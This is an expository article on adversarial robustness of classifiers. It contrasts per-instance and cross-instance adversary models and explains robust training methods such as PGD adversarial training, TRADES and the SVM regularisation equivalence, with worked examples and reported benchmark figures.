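# Per-instance and cross-instance adversary models, and how the choice between them changes a classifier's robustness

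## Adversary models as sets of allowed changes

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed number of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "cat" or "lorry" for a photograph. An attacker can make an otherwise accurate classifier give a wrong answer by altering an input slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. A classifier's robustness depends on which alterations are allowed, so researchers begin with an adversary model, which states what an attacker knows, may change, and by how much. In a per-instance model, the attacker alters every example separately. In a cross-instance model, the changes to different examples constrain one another. For example, the attacker might have a single allowance to divide among a thousand emails, or might have to apply the same change to every photograph. Whether this extra constraint makes the cross-instance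 attacker weaker than the per-instance one depends on the kind of constraint and on how the two allowances compare.

### Boundary, margin, loss and radius

A classifier takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. The simplest kind, a linear classifier, multiplies each number in the input $x$ by a weight in $w$, adds the results and a constant $b$, and outputs "plus" if the total, $w \cdot x + b$, is positive and "minus" if it is negative. A neural network repeats a similar step in many layers, with a nonlinear function between one layer and the next. The weights and constants are the parameters, written $\theta$, and training is the search for good values.

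The decision boundary consists of the inputs at which the answer switches from one class to another. For a linear classifier, the boundary is flat, so it is a point if the inputs lie on a line and a straight line if they lie in a plane. An example's margin is its distance from the boundary, with a minus sign if the example lies on the wrong side.

Training requires a loss, which is a score for how bad an answer is. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. This is what people care about, but it doesn't show how to adjust the classifier's parameters to improve it. The hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - y(w \cdot x + b))$, where the correct label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, starts to grow before an example reaches the boundary and keeps growing beyond it. Neural networks are usually trained with cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the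 correct class.

A norm measures the size of a change. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. The radius $\varepsilon$ is the largest change, measured in a stated norm, that an attacker may make to a single example. With pixel values from 0 to 255, an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8 means that no pixel value may change by more than 8. Against a linear classifier, an attacker with radius $\varepsilon$ can overturn exactly those correct answers whose margin is smaller than $\varepsilon$.

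### Robust training as a minimum over a maximum

The standard formulation for neural networks comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They attach to each data point a set $S$ of allowed changes and look for parameters that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right].$$

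Here $L$ is the loss and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the change to this input that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is over the parameters, which the trainer chooses to keep the loss low even under that change. If the trainer gets the value close to zero, no attack inside $S$ can succeed, including attacks not yet invented.

This notation has the per-instance assumption built in, because the maximum sits inside the average and the attacker picks a new $\delta$ for every $x$. A more general form was already in print. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, treated linear classifiers and wrote out the whole list of changes, one for each of $m$ training examples. Up to details of scaling, sign and an optional penalty on the weights, their problem is

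$$\min_\theta \; \max_{(\delta_1, \dots, \delta_m) \in \Delta} \; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^m L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i).$$

The joint perturbation set $\Delta$ contains every combination of changes that the attacker may make to the examples of a dataset. Any difference between adversary models in the size or pattern of the allowed changes is a difference in $\Delta$.

A per-instance model is a product set, $\Delta = N_1 \times \dots \times N_m$, where $N_i$ holds the changes allowed for example $i$. Xu and colleagues call such sets "box-type". Each example's change can be chosen from its own set regardless of the changes made to the others. A cross-instance model is any set without this property, which means that swapping one example's change between two combinations in $\Delta$ can produce a combination outside $\Delta$. For example, if the changes to two examples can total at most 1,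 then $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are both allowed, but swapping the second example's change between them produces $(1, 1)$, which exceeds the limit.

When the set of allowed changes is a product set, the maximum of the sum equals the sum of the maxima, so the attacker's problem splits into $m$ small problems that can be solved one at a time. This shortcut does not work without the product structure. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, use this difference to explain why training against one common perturbation is the harder optimisation, because the maximum is outside the average and one has to reason about many inputs at once.

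### Three kinds of tie

A shared budget limits the total or average change over all examples, and the attacker may divide it unevenly. Examples near the decision boundary need less change to be misclassified than examples far from it, so the attacker has a reason to favor the closer ones.

An attacker limited to a shared perturbation can't choose a separate change for each input. In the extreme case, the attacker adds one fixed change, called a universal perturbation, to every input. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) gives the example of a semi-transparent sticker on a camera lens, which in effect adds the same pattern to every picture the camera takes. In a milder version, the class-wise perturbation, the attacker adds one fixed change to all inputs of the same class.

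The attacker's goal can also tie inputs together. An attacker may need only one of fifty malicious files to get through, or may want most of a group of inputs to be misclassified. The predictions themselves may also be linked, as when a program classifies a web page partly by the pages that link to it, so that a change to one page alters the prediction for another. In these cases $\Delta$ may well be a product set, but the quantity that the attacker maximises no longer splits into a separate term for each input. Under the definition above, this is a per-instance set with a joint objective, but it behaves like a cross-instance model because the best change to one input depends on what happens to the rest.

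The table lists each model's assumptions. Under all of them, the attacker knows the classifier's design and parameters. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines a white-box attack similarly, but also includes knowledge of the training data.

| Adversary model | What the attacker sees | What the attacker computes | What may change in each input |
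|---|---|---|---|
| Per-instance | The exact input under attack | A new change for every input | Up to $\varepsilon$, whatever happens to the others |
| Shared budget | All the inputs together | How to divide the budget, and the changes themselves | As much as the rest of the budget leaves over |
| Universal perturbation | Samples of similar data, not the inputs under attack | One change, in advance | The same change everywhere, of size up to $\varepsilon$ |
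| Class-wise perturbation | Samples of similar data, and the class of each input under attack | One change per class, in advance | The change for its class, of size up to $\varepsilon$ |
| Shared goal or linked predictions | The group of inputs and the rule that connects the outcomes | A combination of changes with the best joint result | Often up to $\varepsilon$ each |

The demands on a real attacker differ considerably from row to row. According to *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025), individual perturbations require knowledge of the exact input, while universal ones work without access to it. Mummadi and colleagues add that a per-instance attacker has to compute perturbations as the inputs arrive, whereas a universal attacker can do all the work beforehand with samples from the same source. A shared-budget attacker is hard to picture, because it would have to see every future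 input before deciding how much to change each one. The case for this model rests only partly on real opponents, since Xu and colleagues mention spam senders but also unintended mismatches between training and test data.

### Which adversary is stronger

If one joint perturbation set contains another, an attacker with the larger set can make any combination of changes that an attacker with the smaller set can. The maximum over the larger set is therefore at least as high, which is enough to rank the main models at equal radius.

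A universal perturbation $v$ of size at most $\varepsilon$ corresponds to the combination $(v, v, \dots, v)$, which belongs to the per-instance set because each entry respects the radius. Mummadi and colleagues prove the resulting inequalities for any set of changes that includes "no change": the average loss on clean data is at most the loss under the worst universal perturbation, which is at most the loss under per-instance perturbations. They also cover the intermediate cases, where groups of $s$ inputs share a perturbation. If each larger group is the union of two smaller ones, the attacker's best result cannot rise as $s$ doubles.

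If a per-instance attack changes no point by more than $\varepsilon$, the average change is also at most $\varepsilon$, so the attack fits a shared average budget of $\varepsilon$. An attacker with that shared budget is therefore at least as strong as one limited to $\varepsilon$ on each point. Staib and Jegelka prove the general version in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that data must move to turn one distribution into another.

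Three points on a line illustrate the ranking. Suppose a classifier labels points to the right of zero "plus" and points to the left "minus". Examples A, at 0.6, and C, at 1.6, are truly plus, and example B, at −0.6, is truly minus, so the classifier gets all three right. Let $\varepsilon = 1$.

A universal attacker can shift every point one unit to the left, which moves A across the boundary but B further from it. A shift to the right does the reverse, so the attacker gets one error either way. A per-instance attacker can move A left and B right and get two errors, while C ends up at 0.6 and is still classified correctly. An attacker with an average budget of 1 can move the three points by a total of three units. Moving A and B across the boundary takes a little over 0.6 units each, and moving C across takes a little over 1.6. The total is about 2.8, so this attacker can get all three points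 misclassified.

The attacker's best choice depends on the loss as well as the set of allowed changes. With the hinge loss ($w = 1$, $b = 0$), an attack that flips all three examples and applies the leftover 0.2 to any of them reaches a summed loss of about 3.2. The same attacker reaches 3.8 by using all three units on A, which moves A far onto the negative side and leaves B and C unchanged. So an attacker who maximises the hinge loss may cause fewer errors than one who maximises the number of errors. The ranking of the models is the same under both measures, but the attacks that produce it are quite different.

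The ranking also compares the best possible attacks, whereas real attacks are searches that can fail, so a sloppy per-instance search might do worse than a careful universal one. In practice, per-instance attacks do tend to be stronger. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) describes attacks on a detector of synthetic images in which only a band of the picture may change. A single universal perturbation made the detector accept about 35% of fakes as real, a weaker result than that of attacks optimised for each image.

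The condition "at equal radius" matters because the two attackers can be given different radii. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, note that earlier universal attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, used an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 10, while per-instance attacks with a radius of 2 often did considerable damage. When the universal attacker has five times the radius, set inclusion no longer determines which attacker is stronger.

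### Total budgets and average budgets

A total budget of 1 is stricter than a per-instance limit of 1, while an average budget of 1 is looser. If the sizes of all changes add up to at most $\varepsilon$, then no single change can exceed $\varepsilon$, so the total-budget set lies inside the per-instance set. In the example, an attacker with a total budget of 1 can overturn A or B but not both, since overturning both would take more than 1.2. This attacker can therefore cause only one error, compared with two for the per-instance attacker and three for the attacker with an average budget of 1.

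For two examples, each a single number, we can draw these sets with $\delta_1$ on one axis and $\delta_2$ on the other. The per-instance set is a square, and the universal perturbations form one of its diagonals. A total budget of $\varepsilon$ gives a diamond inside the square that touches the middle of each side. An average budget of $\varepsilon$ gives a diamond twice as wide that contains the square, whose corners lie on the diamond's edges.

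Xu and colleagues and Staib and Jegelka both give the attacker a budget shared across examples, but with opposite effects, because the budgets differ in size. Xu and colleagues use a shared budget to weaken the attacker, because they regard simultaneous worst cases across many samples as too pessimistic. One of their sets limits the total change to $c$, while its counterpart for a single example has radius $c$. (For linear classifiers, this leads to ordinary regularisation, a penalty on large weights.) Staib and Jegelka get a stronger attacker because they limit the average change instead. The equivalent total is the average multiplied by the number of examples, so with 50,000 examples, an average of 1 is a total of 50,000.

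### Simulated attacks and real tampering

In adversarial training, the trainer simulates the attacker's changes to the training examples $x_1, \dots, x_m$. The trainer makes altered copies of the examples, chosen to raise the current model's loss, and trains on those. The stored data are unchanged and the labels stay correct. The altered copies stand in for inputs that an attacker may submit once the classifier is in use.

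Poisoning, which is real tampering with stored training data, is a different threat from evasion. NIST distinguishes the two by the stage of the attack and the attacker's capability. A poisoner controls part of the training data, while an evasion attacker modifies the samples that a finished model receives. A poisoner also acts before the trainer, who then unknowingly minimises the loss on corrupted data. In the min-max problem, the trainer moves first and chooses parameters anticipating the attacker's response.

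### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The two can be far apart. Shafahi and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and measured an accuracy of 95.2% on clean images and 9.2% under a universal perturbation.

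A measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used, and a better attack might lower it. Certified accuracy is a proven lower bound on accuracy under every attack that the adversary model allows. For a given test set and adversary model, accuracy under the worst possible attack therefore lies between the certified figure and the measured one. Xu and Singh describe a matching split in training methods. Adversarial training underestimates the inner maximum because it uses whatever attack the search finds, while certified training overestimates it to obtain guarantees.

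Certificates also depend on the adversary model. In the three-point example, the best provable accuracy at $\varepsilon = 1$ is one third against per-instance changes, because only C is safe. Against universal perturbations it is two thirds, because no single shift causes more than one error. This higher figure limits only the number of errors a single shift can cause. Which two points stay correctly classified depends on the shift, since A is vulnerable to one shift and B to the opposite one.

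## Changing each instance independently

The per-instance attacker chooses from a product set, so it can attack each example separately. If a joint attack used anything less than the worst change on one example, the attacker could switch to the worst change there without altering the others, and the total loss would rise. A trainer who simulates this attacker can therefore process the examples in a batch in parallel without weakening the attack.

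The trainer still has to use one set of parameters for all the examples. Li and Spratling (2023), in *Improved Adversarial Training Through Adaptive Instance-wise Loss Smoothing*, point out that a trainer can lower the total loss by letting the loss grow steeper around some examples, provided it flattens by more around others. They saw this happen when they tracked CIFAR-10 images through adversarial training, where the total loss fell but the numbers of very vulnerable and very resistant images both rose.

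### The exact worst change for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the attacker's problem has an exact solution. The hinge loss grows as $y f(x)$ falls, so the attacker wants $y f(x + \delta)$ to be as low as possible. This quantity equals $y f(x) + y\, w \cdot \delta$, and the attacker controls only the last term. If the size of $\delta$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the lowest value of that term is $-\varepsilon \|w\|_*$. Here $\|w\|_*$ is the dual norm of $w$, which is the largest value that $w \cdot u$ can take when $u$ has size at most 1. The loss under the worst change is therefore

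$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - y f(x) + \varepsilon \|w\|_*\right).$$

The dual of the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the worst change is $-y\, \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(w)$, so the attacker moves every number in the input by the full $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction. The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual, and the worst change is $-y\, \varepsilon\, w / \|w\|_2$, which moves the input straight toward the boundary.

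Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the same shift for the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy with two classes. They also noted that the shift grows with the length of the input. If the weights have an average size of $m$ and the input contains $n$ numbers, the attacker can shift the total by $\varepsilon m n$, so many tiny changes add up to a large one. Their linear classifier for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% under an attack with a radius of 0.25 on pixel values from 0 to 1.

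The term $\varepsilon \|w\|_*$ penalizes large weights from inside the maximum. Once $y f(x)$ exceeds $1 + \varepsilon \|w\|_*$ for an example, its loss is zero and the penalty no longer applies to it. A total budget puts the penalty outside the loss, where it never switches off. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore regard the outside penalty as more pessimistic.

The formula for the worst change depends on the input only through its label. An attacker who studies each input therefore does no more damage to a linear classifier than one who prepares two fixed changes in advance, one for each class. Choosing a new change for every input helps the attacker only when the classifier's most harmful direction varies from input to input, as it does in a neural network.

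### One-step and iterated gradient attacks

No comparable formula exists for neural networks in general, so the attacker has to search. The usual guide is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value increases. (Training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters instead.) The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, treats the network as if it were linear around $x$ and takes a single step of full size:

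$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

For a linear classifier, FGSM finds exactly the worst $\ell_\infty$ change. For a neural network it only approximates the worst change, but the result is often damaging. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. After training that gave equal weight to clean and altered copies, the error rate was 17.9%. A network trained with random changes of size $\varepsilon$ to every pixel still misclassified 86.2% of the FGSM images. Random changes are as likely to lower the loss as to raise it, so their effects mostly cancel out.

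Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and computes a new gradient before each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

The projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ returns the result to the nearest allowed input. With an $\ell_\infty$ radius, it moves any pixel value that has changed by more than $\varepsilon$ back to the limit. Mądry and colleagues started each search at a random allowed point and trained a CIFAR-10 network with seven steps of size 2 and a radius of 8. Each parameter update then takes eight gradient computations instead of one.

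PGD may miss the true maximum because the loss has many separate peaks within the allowed region. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The peaks they found were far apart but had very similar heights, which is decent evidence that other gradient searches would not do much better. They acknowledge that an isolated higher peak could still exist.

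Training with one-step attacks takes less computation but can fail badly. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM images with a large radius adapted to the narrow range of changes FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) documents a similar collapse with N-FGSM, which adds random noise before the step. At the smallest of four radii on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class version of CIFAR-10, N-FGSM training reached a robust accuracy of 22.7%, close to the 23.8% from ten-step PGD training. At the largest radius, robust accuracy fell to 0% with N-FGSM training and 4.1% with PGD training.

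All these attacks assume an attacker who sees the exact input, knows the network's parameters and has time to compute a new change for each input. Mądry and colleagues also tested an attacker who lacks the parameters and has to use gradients from another network. Their CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Seven-step PGD with the network's own gradients reduced this to 50.0%, while gradients from an independently trained copy reduced it to 64.2%. With gradients from a copy trained only on clean images, accuracy fell only to 86.0%.

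### How far the boundary can move

To resist every per-instance attack, a classifier must give the correct answer everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of each example, so its decision boundary must stay at least $\varepsilon$ away from all of them. This is impossible if two examples of different classes lie less than $2\varepsilon$ apart, because some input would then be within $\varepsilon$ of both and would need both labels.

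Even where there is enough room, the boundary may have to bend a great deal to fit through the gaps. Mądry and colleagues illustrate this with points that a straight line separates easily, although no straight line separates the squares of allowed changes around them. They found that capacity, roughly the size of the network, mattered a lot for this reason. Some small networks that could learn the ordinary task gave the same answer to every input when trained with PGD.

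The three points on a line show how such a collapse can happen. A (at 0.6) and C (at 1.6) belong to the plus class, B (at −0.6) belongs to the minus class, and $\varepsilon$ is 1. Since A and B are only 1.2 apart, no boundary protects both. A boundary at −0.5 would still be a good choice because it classifies all three clean points correctly and protects A and C.

Minimising the shifted hinge loss does not lead to that boundary. Whatever the value of $b$, the losses of A and B add up to at least $2 + 0.8|w|$, so any classifier with $w \neq 0$ has a total loss above 2. Setting $w = 0$ and $b = 1$ gives a total of exactly 2. This classifier labels every point "plus", so it misclassifies B even without an attack. Compared with the original boundary at zero, robust accuracy rises from one third to two thirds, but clean accuracy falls from 100% to two thirds. The boundary at −0.5 has the same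 robust accuracy with no clean errors, so the drop in clean accuracy here is due to the loss function, not the positions of the points.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate the two ways in which a classifier can fail:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

The robust error $R_{\text{rob}}$ is 100% minus the robust accuracy under the worst allowed attack, and the natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is 100% minus the clean accuracy. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of examples that the classifier gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary. For the three points, the classifier with its boundary at zero has a natural error of 0 and a boundary error of two thirds, while the always-plus classifier has a natural error of one third and a boundary error of 0.

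Zhang and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the correct class alternates every $\varepsilon$. The perfect classifier makes no errors without an attack, but an attacker can make all its answers wrong. A classifier that always answers "plus" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

Their training method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term:

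$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(f(x), f(x + \delta)) \right].$$

The loss has two terms. The first compares the network's outputs on clean data with the correct labels and rewards correct answers. The second penalises any difference between the outputs for an input and its altered copy, regardless of the correct label, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The maximum over alterations is still taken inside the average over inputs, so the simulated attacker is per-instance.

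The factor $1/\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 for ResNet-18, a mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST, with a smaller radius relative to the pixel range than most MNIST tests use, they gained more than four points of robust accuracy and lost only about a quarter of a point of clean accuracy, so the tradeoff evidently depends on the data.

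### A separate radius for each example

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, blame much of the loss in clean accuracy on using the same radius for all examples. They show a CIFAR-10 picture of a bird that can be changed into something like a deer within a radius of 8. A network that labelled every image within that radius "bird" would misclassify any such deer it was later given. However, the deer pictures are not in the training set, so the example doesn't show that two real photographs of different classes are too close together.

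The method keeps a radius $\varepsilon_i$ for each training image and adjusts it on every pass through the data. The radius grows if the network withstands a PGD attack at a slightly larger radius, and shrinks if the network fails at the current one. Training starts with about ten passes at a uniform radius, because an untrained network fails on nearly every image and the radii would otherwise collapse immediately. Images that the network misclassifies even without an attack go into training unaltered.

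With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adaptive radii raised clean accuracy from 83.2% to 87.3% but lowered robust accuracy under a 1,000-step PGD attack from 42.4% to 41.2%. On CIFAR-100, they raised clean accuracy from 55.1% to 63.9% and lowered robust accuracy from 19.9% to 17.1%.

The trade-off was less favorable on ImageNet, where the uniform training radius was 16. Compared with uniform training, adaptive training raised the ResNet-50 network's clean accuracy from 51.0% to 62.7%, and its accuracy against attacks with a radius of 4 from 50.9% to 61.5%. But against attacks with a radius of 16, accuracy fell from 35.8% to 22.7%. The adaptive method therefore improves accuracy on clean images and under small changes, but reduces it under large ones.

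Giving each image its own radius $\varepsilon_i$ still makes the joint perturbation set a product of the individual sets, though their sizes differ. The trainer fixes every radius before the simulated attack begins, and perturbing one image up to its limit doesn't reduce the limit for another. Under a shared budget the changes are also unequal, but the attacker decides how to divide the budget. Real attackers can ignore the trainer's radii, so Balaji and colleagues tested all their networks at uniform radii.

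Li and Spratling think that this kind of method adjusts protection in the wrong direction. In their experiments, some images kept their correct label after changes about 30 times the training radius, which left them hardly recognisable to a person. They argue that training had already overprotected these images, so it makes little sense to give them even larger radii. Their own method adds protection to the most vulnerable images, whose radii Balaji and colleagues would shrink. However, Balaji and colleagues aimed to recover clean accuracy at a given level of robustness, whereas Li and Spratling aimed to raise robustness, and reached a robust accuracy of 59.3% on CIFAR-10 without extra training data.

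### Scores on CIFAR-10 in 2025 and 2026

The best models now score well above these figures. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests every entry with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Bunzel (2026) analysed its 186 adversarially trained models in *VanillaBench*. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8 has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy.

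In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues reported a clean accuracy of 95.76% and a robust accuracy of 74.97% at the same radius. Their network, a vision transformer, cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another. They trained it with TRADES on a mixture of real photographs and a much larger number of images generated by a diffusion model.

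| Training method | Source | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack used in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | Balaji and colleagues | 95.5% | 0.0% | PGD, 1,000 steps |
| PGD, uniform radius | Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 45.8% | PGD, 20 steps |
| TRADES | Zhang and colleagues | 84.9% | 56.4% | PGD, 1,000 steps |
| Adaptive radii | Balaji and colleagues | 91.3% | 46.5% | PGD, 1,000 steps |
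| TRADES with generated images | Wu and colleagues | 95.8% | 75.0% | AutoAttack |
| Most robust RobustBench entry | Bunzel | 93.6% | 75.3% | AutoAttack |

The attacks differ, as do the networks' design and size, so small gaps in the table mean little. The rise since 2019 is too large for differences between the attacks to explain, especially as AutoAttack is generally harder to withstand than PGD alone.

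### Whether more data removes the cost

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which no amount of clean training data makes a classifier robust. The label is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature agrees with the label with probability $p$, for example 95%. Many weak features are each very noisy and lean only slightly towards the label, by $\eta$ on average. Averaging the weak features gives an accuracy above 99%, so a classifier trained on clean data will rely on them.

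An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a radius of $2\eta$ can reverse every weak feature's correlation with the label. An attacked plus example whose strong feature is right then looks exactly like a clean minus example whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier must give both the same answer, so it can only get the rare clean case right by getting the common attacked case wrong. A classifier with a clean error of at most $e$ therefore has a robust accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\, e$. With $p = 0.95$, a clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%, while a classifier that uses only the strong feature has clean and robust accuracies of 95%.

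In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues studied a task in which each class forms a Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions and an accurate and robust classifier exists. A single example can be enough to learn a classifier with 99% clean accuracy, but to learn one that is robust at a fixed radius, any algorithm needs a number of examples that grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$. The conflict between accuracy and robustness in this task comes from a shortage of data, so enough data resolves it.

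Both proofs require only an attacker who makes one fixed change per class, without inspecting individual inputs. The obstacles would therefore remain if the trainer replaced the per-instance attacker with a class-wise one of the same radius.

The main question is which of the two tasks real photographs resemble more. Human vision seems to show that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use brittle features that people ignore.

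Experiments give some support to each side. Schmidt and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but reached only 47% accuracy on attacked test images, as one would expect if it had too little training data. Tsipras and colleagues varied the size of the training set. With few examples, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. Adding more examples shrank this benefit and eventually made the adversarially trained networks less accurate on clean images than the ordinary ones.

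The strongest evidence that more data helps comes from Wu and colleagues. When they trained a smaller transformer on the original CIFAR-10 images alone, it reached 77.2% accuracy on clean images and 56.9% under a 40-step PGD attack. With a mixture that was 90% generated images, it reached 94.4% and 73.8%. Raising the weight that TRADES gives to its robustness term from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1% and robust accuracy by about half a point, so in this range giving up clean accuracy did not improve robustness. But these comparisons are all between robust networks, and an ordinary network might also have gained from the additional images.

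Bunzel found that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models are on average 5.9 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary model, which scores 99.5%. Wu and colleagues' network is 3.7 points below that score. The gap is wider on harder datasets, at 13.1 points on ImageNet and 21.2 on CIFAR-100. Some of the gap comes from differences in design, since the best ordinary models are rarely the same type as the robust ones. When Bunzel matched each robust CIFAR-10 model to an ordinary one of the same or a related design, the average gap was still 7.6 points, though this average includes many older and weaker models.

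More data has clearly reduced the accuracy lost to robust training on CIFAR-10, but it is harder to say whether still more data would eliminate the last few points of that loss. Finding out would require training ordinary and robust versions of the same network on the same growing supply of images and checking whether the accuracy gap between them keeps closing.

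## A total budget in linear classifiers

A support vector machine, or SVM, is a linear classifier whose trainer minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights:

$$\min_{w,b} \; c\,\|w\|_* + \sum_{i=1}^m \max\left(0,\; 1 - y_i(w \cdot x_i + b)\right).$$

The constant $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. The usual argument for the penalty is that small weights keep the classifier simple, so it is less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. Xu and colleagues showed that, if no flat boundary separates the two classes, the penalised loss also equals the loss under the worst attack by someone who may change the training examples by a total of $c$.

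The SVM objective has a single norm term, outside the maximums for the individual examples, because its attacker has one budget for the whole dataset. In the per-instance hinge loss, where the attacker has a separate budget for each example, a norm term appears inside every example's maximum.

### Sets that limit the total change

Xu and colleagues build their joint perturbation sets from what they call an atomic uncertainty set, a set $N_0$ of changes to a single example. $N_0$ must include zero change, be bounded, and be symmetric, meaning the attacker can raise a linear classifier's output by as much as they can lower it. Every ball centred on zero qualifies, but a lopsided polygon may not.

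A sublinear aggregated uncertainty set is any set of joint perturbations that contains a small set $N^-$ and lies inside a larger set $N^+$, both built from $N_0$. In $N^-$, the attacker picks one example, changes it by any member of $N_0$ and leaves the others alone. In $N^+$, the attacker divides the total budget into shares $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_m$ that add up to 1, and changes each example $i$ by $\alpha_i \delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ belongs to $N_0$.

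They give three such sets, all built from the ball of radius $c$. The largest is the total budget, $\sum_i \|\delta_i\| \le c$. The smallest lets the attacker change only one example, by up to $c$. The set $\sum_i \sqrt{c\,\|\delta_i\|} \le c$ lies between them. Under it, an attacker who changes two examples equally can change each by only $c/4$, compared with $c/2$ under the total budget. For two examples that are single numbers, the total-budget set is a diamond, the one-example set is a cross formed by the diamond's diagonals, and the square-root set is a four-pointed star with sides that curve inward.

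None of these is a product set, the kind that earlier work on robust SVMs had used.

### Why the penalty equals the worst attack

Theorem 3 in the 2008 version covers non-separable data, meaning data that no flat boundary divides correctly. For any sublinear aggregated set $\Delta$ and any classifier,

$$\max_{(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_m) \in \Delta} \sum_{i=1}^m \max\left(0,\, 1 - y_i f(x_i + \delta_i)\right) = \max_{\delta \in N_0} w \cdot \delta \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^m \max\left(0,\, 1 - y_i f(x_i)\right).$$

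Corollary 4 takes $N_0$ to be the ball of radius $c$, which turns the first term on the right into $c\|w\|_*$. (The 2009 journal version numbers these results Proposition 4 and Theorem 3.) The two sides are equal for every $w$ and $b$, so the same classifiers minimise both. Many SVMs penalise the squared norm instead, but Xu and colleagues note that the two penalties are equivalent up to a change in $c$.

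The proof first shows that the worst attack adds at least $c\|w\|_*$ to the loss, and then that it adds no more. Because the data are non-separable, any classifier the trainer picks leaves at least one example on the wrong side of the boundary. That example's hinge loss is already positive, so it rises in proportion to any further push in the harmful direction. An attacker who uses the whole budget on that example raises the total loss by exactly $c\|w\|_*$ and leaves the other examples' losses unchanged.

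No other division of the budget raises the total loss by more. If example $i$ receives the share $\alpha_i$, the attacker can raise $1 - y_i f(x_i)$ by at most $\alpha_i c\|w\|_*$. The hinge loss rises by at most the same amount, because $\max(0, a + p) \le \max(0, a) + p$ whenever $p \ge 0$. Since the shares add up to 1, the total rise is at most $c\|w\|_*$.

This also explains why three sets with such different shapes lead to the same penalty, since each contains the concentrated attack and nothing more harmful.

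The concentrated attack hits an example that the classifier already gets wrong, so it raises the hinge loss without causing a new error, and a spammer would gain nothing from it. The penalised loss is still an upper bound, though possibly a loose one, on the number of errors after any attack within the budget, because every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1.

### Six examples on a line

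Suppose the plus examples lie at 2, 1 and −0.5, and the minus examples at −2, −1 and 0.5. The plus example at −0.5 lies below the minus example at 0.5, so no threshold separates the classes.

With $w = 1$ and $b = 0$, the four well-placed examples have no loss and the two misplaced ones have a loss of 1.5 each, for a total of 3. An attacker with a total budget of 3 can move the plus example at −0.5 three units to the left. This raises its loss from 1.5 to 4.5 and the total to 6, which is the clean loss of 3 plus a penalty of $3 \times |w|$.

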